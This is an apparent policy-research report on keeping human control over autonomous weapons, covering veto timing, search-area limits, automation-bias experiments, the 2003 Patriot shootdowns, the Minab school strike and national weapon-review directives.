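The requirement for link failure also shows when control ends. The munition needs two seconds to detect that the link has failed and five to divert, so if the link fails in the last seven seconds before impact, the strike goes ahead. The commander knows this cutoff before launch, and testers can measure it.

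The last column is less reassuring, because the armed force or its supplier holds nearly all the evidence. Records are harder to falsify when they are split between bodies that don't report to each other. For example, the test agency could keep the fingerprint of the approved profile where the launching unit can't alter it.

A small munition destroys its own recorder when it hits something, because the warhead is so close to the memory chip. Investigators will therefore rely mostly on data the munition transmitted before impact, which will be missing if the enemy jammed the link. This is another reason, besides the loss of the veto, to forbid attacks without a link. An army that wants to allow them should have to show that it can record what the munition's sensors detected in some other way.

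### Why area is a form of control

A limit on area may look like an administrative detail compared with a human veto, but it can do more to prevent wrongful strikes. The expected number of civilian objects that the munition wrongly accepts as targets is:

expected wrongful acceptances = lookalikes per square kilometre × area searched × probability of wrongly accepting each one

Suppose there are 0.5 lookalikes per square kilometre and the munition wrongly accepts each with a probability of 0.001. A search of 400 square kilometres passes over 200 lookalikes and gives 0.2 expected wrongful acceptances. A search of 40 square kilometres passes over 20 and gives 0.02. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful acceptance is about 18 per cent in the larger area and 2 per cent in the smaller.

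The calculation assumes that the munition examines each lookalike once, that the density and the average error rate are the same in both areas, that nobody intervenes, and that the munition searches the whole area instead of stopping when it finds a real radar. A munition that does stop early examines fewer lookalikes, so its risk is lower.

The most doubtful assumption is that the munition looks at each object only once. A loitering munition circles and may examine the same crane many times. If it makes twelve passes over the larger area and each look carries an independent chance of error, the expected number of wrongful acceptances rises from 0.2 to 2.4, and the chance of at least one is about 91 per cent. If the errors come from fixed features, so that the software either always or never misidentifies a given crane, the extra passes add no risk. The actual figures are probably somewhere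 in between, since light and viewing angle change from pass to pass but the crane does not. A limit on duration therefore matters partly because it limits the number of looks.

An army could instead reach 0.02 in the larger area by improving the software to cut the error probability from 0.001 to 0.0001. But an auditor can measure the area from a flight track, while showing that the error rate is that low takes a very large number of trials, and the result may not hold in a different landscape.

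Limiting the search area is not enough if the area contains many lookalikes. With five per square kilometre, as there might be around a port, a 40 square kilometre search again gives 0.2 expected wrongful acceptances. The specification therefore also limits the density of lookalikes and requires imagery from the same day.

The limit puts the army at a considerable disadvantage. A circle of 40 square kilometres has a radius of about 3.6 kilometres, and a radar vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could get from the centre to the edge in a little over five minutes. The army would need recent and fairly exact intelligence before each launch, and would sometimes have to leave alone a radar that is then used to shoot down one of its aircraft. This disadvantage is also part of how the limit works, because it makes people find out roughly where the target is before they launch.

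### When a veto is only nominal

According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so. Whether there is enough time depends on the total time it takes for the alert to reach the operator, the operator to assess it, the stop command to travel back and the munition to turn away. If that total exceeds the warning time, the veto is nominal because it cannot affect the strike.

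Boulanin and colleagues estimate that link delays for such weapons range from milliseconds to minutes. The table below assumes a delay of two seconds each way in most cases, 15 seconds for the operator's assessment and five seconds for the munition to divert. Warning time runs from when the munition sends the alert to the expected impact.

| Case | Link delay, both ways | Assessment | Stopping | Total | Warning | Result |
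|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munition sends the alert as it starts to dive | 4 s | 15 s | 5 s | 24 s | 10 s | 14 s too late |
| Munition sends the alert 30 s before impact | 4 s | 15 s | 5 s | 24 s | 30 s | 6 s to spare |
| Same, but through a slower relay | 12 s | 15 s | 5 s | 32 s | 30 s | 2 s too late |
| Same as the second case, but two alerts arrive together | 4 s | 30 s for the second alert | 5 s | 39 s | 30 s | 9 s too late for the second |

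The first case is the natural design, because the software reports an action to the operator when the action starts. A dive from 1,000 metres at 100 metres per second lasts ten seconds, so even an excellent operator would be too late. To give 30 seconds' warning, the munition has to follow its chosen target for 20 seconds before it dives. The delay gives the radar's crew time to notice the munition and shoot at it, so an army may well resist the requirement.

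The assessment time should be the time within which trained operators finish 95 per cent of their assessments, measured when they are tired and busy as well as when they are fresh. An average is too short, because if the typical operator needs 15 seconds and the schedule allows only 15, about half of all assessments will finish too late.

The last case in the table shows why a specification should limit the number of munitions each operator supervises. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles, plus the number of payloads on them, plus one safety officer. Four munitions with one payload each would need nine people. Many armies want autonomous weapons partly to reduce staffing, so they won't like this requirement. The formula is easy to audit, but a unit could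 satisfy it and still give each of the nine people only eight seconds.

A rule that requires approval fails more safely than one that allows only a veto, because the munition doesn't attack if the operator is too slow to approve a strike, but does if the operator is too slow to veto it. Approval can still become a formality, and Boulanin and colleagues say that such systems could be autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems". The same arithmetic can help detect this. If an assessment takes 15 seconds and the records show that an operator approved strikes four seconds apart, the operator was not assessing them.

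A veto is nominal if the operator has too little time to use it, and anyone with the design figures can check this before the army buys the weapon. Having enough time does not guarantee an effective veto, because the operator may still have a poor picture of the situation or simply trust the machine. If the time is too short, the army can give operators more warning or fewer munitions to supervise. It can also stop counting the veto as a control and compensate with tighter limits on area, duration and targets. Navies already do something like this with the Phalanx.

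### Fixed numbers or open wording

Boulanin and colleagues doubt that rules should contain figures like these. They write that it may be difficult, "and perhaps counterproductive", to define criteria for human control in technical detail. They want rules to focus on human obligations, so that they stay relevant as technology changes. A limit of 40 square kilometres could become needlessly strict if the software improves, or too lax within a week if an enemy puts out decoys or a convoy of aid lorries arrives.

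Fixed numbers also encourage minimal compliance. If the rule requires 30 seconds' warning, manufacturers will supply 30 even where 60 would have been easy. Commanders can also get around the limits by dividing a large search into several missions. Ten munitions sent into ten adjoining 40-square-kilometre boxes search 400 square kilometres in total, which brings the expected number of wrongful acceptances back to 0.2 even though every mission complied. The cap of two munitions per authorisation only partly prevents this, because a commander can sign five authorisations in a row.

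These are good objections to particular numbers, but open wording is worse because almost no record could show a breach. If the rule requires an "appropriate" area, the auditor can only ask whether the commander considered the area appropriate, and the commander will say yes. Somebody also still has to choose numbers, because the munition can't fly without a search boundary, a time limit and a confidence threshold. If the rule doesn't specify them, that person may be a programmer or a junior officer, and nobody else may ever see the figures.

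A treaty could name the items that every specification must cover and leave the figures to each state. Each state would have to set figures for each weapon before using it, give reasons for them and review them by a fixed date. The figures could then change without a new treaty. States might set permissive figures, and other governments would not know unless they could see them. But a state's own lawyers, auditors and parliament could challenge a written figure.

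Some requirements can also vary with the circumstances. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed "if-then" rules that link the mission, the place and the weapon's task to the kind of human control the law requires. For the radar-hunting munition, such a rule might allow a larger area if imagery shows no lookalikes, and require a smaller one if the operator is likely to lose the link. A state could go further and limit the expected number of wrongful acceptances across a whole operation, which would also cover searches of adjoining boxes. That limit would allow larger searches as the software improved, but it would depend on the error rate, which is the hardest figure to establish. It would be safer to set a fixed maximum area as well, so that an optimistic test report could not justify an arbitrarily large search.

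The general duty must remain in force alongside the numbers, so that nobody can use them as a defence when the facts have changed. If the operator sees a school bus pull up beside the radar and there is still time to stop the munition, complying with all eight requirements does not make the strike lawful.

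## How well people supervise automated weapons

The specification for the radar-hunting munition requires 30 seconds' warning for the operator and a working stop command. Engineers can test both, but the operator still has to notice that the target is wrong, believe it and act in time. People often fail at this for several reasons, so a remedy for one kind of failure may not help with another.

### Four ways supervision fails

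Automation bias leads people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman et al., 2024) tested how people respond to such advice, using 135 participants in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, and each image had a symbol that meant enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot agree or disagree, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

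The robot's answers were random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, so such a warning is not enough to prevent overreliance. But the task mostly tested memory, and participants were unsure of their first answers, rating their confidence at about 55 out of 100. They also received no feedback on their accuracy, so they could not learn that the robot's advice was useless.

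People lose vigilance over time even when trust in a machine plays no part. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy dropped by about 10 to 15 per cent within half an hour. Reliable automation adds to the problem. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had a few dozen volunteers fly a simulated aircraft by hand while managing fuel and monitoring an automated system that checked the engines. They caught 82 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant.

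An operator can also be alert and still not understand what is happening. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this loss of situational awareness in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system that later failed. People who had left more of the decisions to the system understood their situation less well and took longer to decide after it failed. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the same problem from more than 35 years of work on the US Army's air defences. The general who commissioned the Army's review of its 2003 accidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley explains that crews spent that minute trying to work out what was happening.

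Even an alert, well-informed and sceptical operator can fail under time pressure. The veto calculation shows whether such a person can respond in time, but not how many mistakes they make when they hurry. The best-known experiment on military automation bias, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gives only a rough idea of the effect of time pressure. Its 9,000 adult participants changed their answers after advice about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined tighter time limits with pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from time pressure.

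### From the public to military cadets

Horowitz and Kahn's study, published in 2024, covered nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

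People who knew least about AI switched their answers after its advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. This is plausible, but switching measures reliance, not overconfidence, and it includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, hardly better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

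In May 2025 the same researchers and a colleague gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while being told this made little difference to civilians.

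Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they interpret as algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of machines. That figure is probably much too high. The analysis contains 516 cadet rounds, close to the roughly 519 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, 44 per cent of them with advice). The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and so had no reason to switch.

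The result for wrong advice is more encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice questions right and civilians 52 per cent, the two surveys were three years apart, and all the cadets were at one American academy. Other research does suggest that expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, while the other four all tested experts on work like their own.

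A short quiz does not closely reproduce the conditions of a night watch. None of the cadets had spent weeks watching a machine make correct decisions, which is the experience that makes people careless. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An army will presumably deploy only weapons that are right nearly all the time, so its operators will work under the condition that produced more errors.

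### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army used the automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for people to direct each step.

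The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the crew of a Patriot battery fired at it. As the Tornado descended, its flight path matched the battery's stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered a coded radio query, had a fault unknown to the aircrew. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

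The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

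The crew's final check of the machine's classification failed in this case. They were "in the loop" in the ordinary sense, but almost everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system they were supposed to check.

After this accident, according to Hawley, commanders tried to add a safeguard by keeping Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a "second look" before the system fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

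In this case the tactical director, who had the authority to release fire, either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under stress, and so gave an order to shoot without meaning to. The second check before firing depended on someone understanding the system's state when that was hardest to do.

The official account puts more of the blame on the soldiers. According to NBC News, Central Command's summary found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as a missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but gave no details. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley, who led the Army's later work on operator vigilance, thinks the board was judging in hindsight, and that in both accidents the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had cut training and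 put less experienced crews on the system, although Hawley had warned about these problems in 1992.

The task was so difficult because real targets were rare compared with friendly aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine real missiles. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties, which made up two of its eleven engagements. When real targets are so rare, even a tiny error rate makes a large share of the alarms false, and an operator who has learned to trust alarms will act on them. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

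Much of this was settled long before the war. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) mainly blames a development process in which the Army and its contractor tested whether operators could cope only when it was too late to change the design. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, similarly argues that in newer systems the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. An inquiry that examines only the last minute before an incident will therefore tend to blame the operator.

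### The strike on the school at Minab

The missiles that struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, were reportedly Tomahawks, which fly to a target that people have chosen beforehand. The AI in question was Maven, a decision-support system, so the strike did not involve a LAWS. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The strike is relevant to LAWS only for what it suggests about human review.

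The attack took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that a US airstrike caused them and was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In September the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

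The explanation of how the strike happened comes from press reports. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the unreleased review, who blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which develops Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know whether Claude had played any part in this strike.

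David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but the important question is what that person checked. If the reports are right, the intelligence and images were out of date. A reviewer who carefully compared Maven's recommendation with the same old files would have found that they matched, and could have approved the strike in good faith. Automation bias would make this worse, but an unbiased reviewer with outdated images would also have failed.

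The pace of the campaign is concerning, but it is weaker evidence of careless review than it seems. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. But many people worked in parallel and may have prepared some targets long before, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. An investigator would need to know when the reviewer opened the file, which images it contained, how old they were and whether the reviewer consulted any other source to find out whether the review was real.

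Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The software could help if it flags old images or finds newer ones, but a second program that reads the same files as the first would probably repeat its mistake.

### How much the remedies help

The West Point comparison is the most promising evidence for training, but a proper test would assign soldiers to different courses at random and examine them months later. After 2003 the Army added training scenarios based on the accidents and taught Patriot operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses had not become much longer, that crews still changed jobs before they were proficient, and that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events did not go as expected.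 Training seems to help most with failures that instructors have already seen.

Having the machine explain its recommendations is a popular remedy with poor results. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People working with the AI were no more accurate than when they saw only its answer and its confidence. In a weapon system, an explanation can make a wrong target seem reasonable. It's probably better to show operators how the system performed in tests under similar conditions, since the cadets did adjust their reliance to what they heard about testing. Good displays matter for experienced people too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that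 interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots.

The 1993 flight simulation fairly directly supports limiting supervisors' workload. When volunteers only had to monitor the automation, they caught nearly all its failures, and its constant reliability no longer harmed their performance. A rule could therefore bar supervisors from other duties while a munition is searching. The experiment doesn't show how many munitions one person can watch or, because its sessions lasted 30 minutes, how well people monitor over an eight-hour shift.

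Forced delay also has some experimental support. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people wait for an AI's advice, ask for it, or decide for themselves first. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. Deciding first is not enough to prevent deference, because participants in Holbrook's experiment decided first and still gave way to the robot most of the time.

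Delaying a weapon's use helps if useful new information arrives in time, but it can be dangerous if the threat is real. Another half minute of radar data might have saved the Tornado, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the delay could have killed the Patriot crew. At Minab, another half hour with the same old photographs would not have helped the school.

An independent second check could in principle do more than any of these. If two people each miss one wrong target in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one wrong target in a hundred will get past both. But if they look at the same display, the second person may miss nearly everything the first missed, and the combined rate could stay close to one in ten. The second look before the F/A-18 was shot down had this weakness because it relied on the same false track.

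The people who do the second check should also be somewhat independent of the AI. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away. A second checker should therefore use a different source, such as fresh imagery, and record a judgement before seeing the machine's. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force went further and stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation. The units did not fire again during the invasion, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so nobody learned whether the extra check would have hindered missile defence.

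### When the machine is the better judge

People also make serious mistakes without automation bias. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. In 2003 a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile.

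On the Vincennes, the sensors outperformed the crew, but the combination of ship and crew failed partly because of the Aegis display. Ding explains that the display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, although an engineer had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. In combat, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments and calculate the change in their heads or on paper.

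Automation has also had successes. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had certainly or probably intercepted all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused any damage. Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts that a large missile attack would overwhelm people who tried to control each interception. A rule requiring human approval would then lead to deaths.

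This argument is strongest for narrow, physical questions, such as whether an object is a ballistic missile heading for a city. It is much weaker for questions such as whether a building is still a barracks. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the early use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which instead rose. The rise counts against assuming that better software will spare civilians, but it doesn't prove that the AI targeting was to blame, because other parts of a military campaign can change at the same time.

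To find out how well people supervise a particular weapon, testers should run the same cases with the machine alone, with people alone and with both together. Wrong targets should be as rare as they are in practice, operators should be as tired and busy as they would be on duty, and some cases should be ones neither the designers nor the instructors expected. Testers would have to count the lawful strikes that people wrongly stopped as well as the unlawful ones they let through. The results would also show whether people can verify targets with greater confidence than the machine, which is Sari's test for delegation.

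Suppose that in 1,000 engagements the machine picks the wrong target 10 times. A supervisor stops 6 of those strikes, but also stops 5 per cent of the 990 correct ones, or about 50. For a munition that seeks out radars, this could be worthwhile, because it prevents six wrongful strikes and the army can attack most of the spared radars later. For a gun that protects a ship, the same supervisor would let about 50 incoming missiles through.

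## Legal review during design and purchase

A supervisor may improve one weapon's results and worsen another's, so someone has to assess each weapon together with the people who will operate it. Before a war, the main opportunity to do this is the legal review, in which a state examines whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. If the review starts before the design is final, the lawyers can ask for a different screen, a longer warning or a smaller search area.

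### Article 36 and the states it binds

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon or a new way of fighting. The state must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. The review therefore has to start while the weapon is still being studied. A state that buys a finished weapon abroad needs its own review, because the seller's country may have joined fewer treaties.

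The article is one sentence long and doesn't specify who must do the review, what evidence they need or whether anyone else may see the result. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), points out that it doesn't define "new" or "weapon" either. The missing definitions matter for AI because developers keep changing the software, and a program that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon.

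More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, so most governments have this duty, but states outside it, such as the United States, have no such treaty obligation. The ICRC has argued that every state should review its weapons, because a state that doesn't can hardly be sure it is obeying the law. That is persuasive as practical advice, but lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires a formal review. The Pentagon has required reviews under its own rules since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed.

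Far fewer states are known to have a regular review procedure. Estimates have usually been around 20 or lower, but no official count exists because Article 36 does not require states to report their reviews. The estimates may omit states that review their weapons quietly and include some that do so only occasionally.

### How a munition goes through review

The radar-hunting munition from the earlier specification searches with a camera and lets its operator veto a strike. When the army first proposes it, the lawyers have only a description, but they can already ask for tests on cranes and drilling rigs, and for a live picture wide enough to show nearby civilians.

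Later they need a fuller file, which would contain:

- the target profile, and the places and circumstances in which the army expects to use the munition
- test results, including wrong acceptances and the conditions in which they occurred
- the operating procedure, including the search area, the number of munitions per operator and what happens if the link fails
- evidence that trained operators can do what the procedure requires of them
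- data on the warhead's effects

The lawyers first check whether a treaty bans this type of weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. Then they ask whether its users could comply with the rules on attacks in the circumstances the army expects. This last question is fairly easy to answer for a rifle, because the soldier who fires it also verifies the target, whereas an autonomous weapon does part of the verification itself. Sari therefore thinks definitions should focus on how the operator and the system divide the work. That division also determines what a reviewer has to examine, since reviewing only the software or only the operator's instructions would not be enough.

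Reviewers can find it hard to decide what counts as part of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The review would then include the software that suggests where to send the munition. It would catch errors that a review of the munition alone would miss, but lawyers would have to repeat the review whenever the army connected a new sensor.

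Because Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", the lawyers can approve the munition, refuse it or approve it with limits on its use. Under a Swedish government ordinance of 2007, if the country's review body finds a legal problem, it must urge the agency concerned to change the design, limit how the forces may use the weapon or consider another one.

### When the operating procedure decides the result

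Suppose the army submits two procedures for the same munition. Under the first, the munition searches 40 square kilometres of thinly populated land, staff check that day's imagery for lookalikes, and the operator gets 30 seconds' warning before a strike. Under the second, the munition has no radio link and searches a port. The lawyers could reasonably approve the first use and refuse the second, because the port has far more civilian objects that the camera could mistake for a radar, and nobody could stop the strike.

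An approval for "the munition" would therefore be too broad. The approval should name the procedure the lawyers examined and state which parts are conditions of approval. If a human veto is one of those parts, the reviewers need proof that operators can use it in time. Without that proof, they should disregard the veto.

They also have to make sure that the limits reach the crew, who may never see the legal opinion. The army can put the limits in the manual, the rules of engagement and the training course, but a tired or hurried crew may ignore them. It can instead build some limits into the software, so that the munition rejects a search area above 40 square kilometres. A software limit is harder to break, but an enemy who learns of it could exploit it, and it does not ensure that the operator understands what is on the screen.

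Lawyers reviewing a weapon can check whether someone will be in a position to notice and act if, for example, a school bus stops beside a targeted radar, or whether the operating limits make such a situation very unlikely. They can't establish in advance that every strike will be lawful, because they can't know whether a bus will be beside a particular radar next year.

### The American directive and its senior review

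The United States has two separate checks. Military lawyers review all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that the forces intend to buy or modify. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

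The directive requires developers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". At the first approval, officials verify that the design makes this possible and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they must verify that the interfaces, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to allow it, and that the legal review is complete. Requiring a demonstration is a strength because officials have little more than a plan to judge at the design stage. But the directive does not define what level of judgment is appropriate or require a person to approve each strike.

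Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review but not from the legal one, including weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. Phalanx seems to fit the second description. The radar-hunting munition does not, because it searches for targets. To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must let people end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a gun whose crew has only a nominal veto should not qualify. The programme must document why it claims an exemption.

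The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the requirements for human judgement and legal review, so on a plain reading those still apply. But after a waiver, the service that wants the weapon and its own lawyers would decide whether the weapon meets those requirements.

When the 2023 version of the directive came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. The directive is best understood as a procedure for making senior officials take responsibility for a decision. It does not list features that would require them to refuse approval.

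### What changed in 2026

The January 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). By then the Pentagon had begun pushing to adopt AI faster. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and an order implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

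On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the Pentagon to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review the directive every year. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Regular revision makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but it also gives each administration a regular opportunity to loosen the conditions without asking Congress.

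The memorandum requires the update to respect the chain of command, and requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An army could meet that definition by correcting a munition after a bad strike, even if nobody had judged the target beforehand. The memorandum doesn't say whether the Pentagon should keep the requirement for human judgement. Just Security, a legal website, argued while the update was pending that the directive needed tighter definitions rather than a complete overhaul.

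Some members of Congress want to put a condition into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force. *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported in late October that Congress was considering at least some safeguards. A statute would be much harder to loosen than a directive, because the Pentagon could waive it only if Congress had allowed it to.

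### Britain and Ukraine

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 on dependable AI, covers all defence projects that include AI, from office software to weapons. It is much wider in this respect than the American directive, although it would not cover an automatic gun that uses no AI. Each major part of the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure suitable procedures are in place.

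JSP 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. A related British policy document goes further and calls for "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement that suits the context. Both phrases leave the ministry to decide how much oversight or control is enough for a particular munition. Military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre carry out the Article 36 review separately. The ministry has published a description of how they work but does not routinely publish their findings.

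Ukraine's system is built for speed. Goussac and Boulanin describe Brave1, a state programme whose online market lets military units buy directly from a choice of more than 1,000 products. Products that Brave1 funds or lists must reportedly pass a legal and ethical review against Ukrainian law, humanitarian law and NATO-compatible standards, but few details of that review are public. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose regulation of military AI. This is understandable for a country under invasion. A central review of each product could still work well if every unit used the product as the reviewers expected.

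| | Is human involvement a condition? | Who can waive it? | What is public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, as a design requirement, with senior officials checking some weapons | The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review; the waiver clause does not reach the design requirement | The directive, but it does not require publication of approvals, refusals or waivers |
| United Kingdom | Yes, as ministry policy | The ministry can change its policy, but cannot lawfully skip the Article 36 review | JSP 936 and a description of the legal review |
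| Ukraine | Unclear | Unclear, though Ukraine too is bound by Article 36 | The existence of a review and its general criteria |

American legislators get more information about lethal autonomous weapons than the public does. A law passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year until 2029 on those it has approved and deployed.

### Software updates and the one-off review

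Military purchasing developed around hardware that stayed much the same for decades. According to Goussac and Boulanin, representatives of the defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI product timelines run to weeks or months. If a legal review takes 90 days and the manufacturer updates the munition's software every two weeks, six updates will arrive before the review ends, and the version the lawyers approve will no longer be in use.

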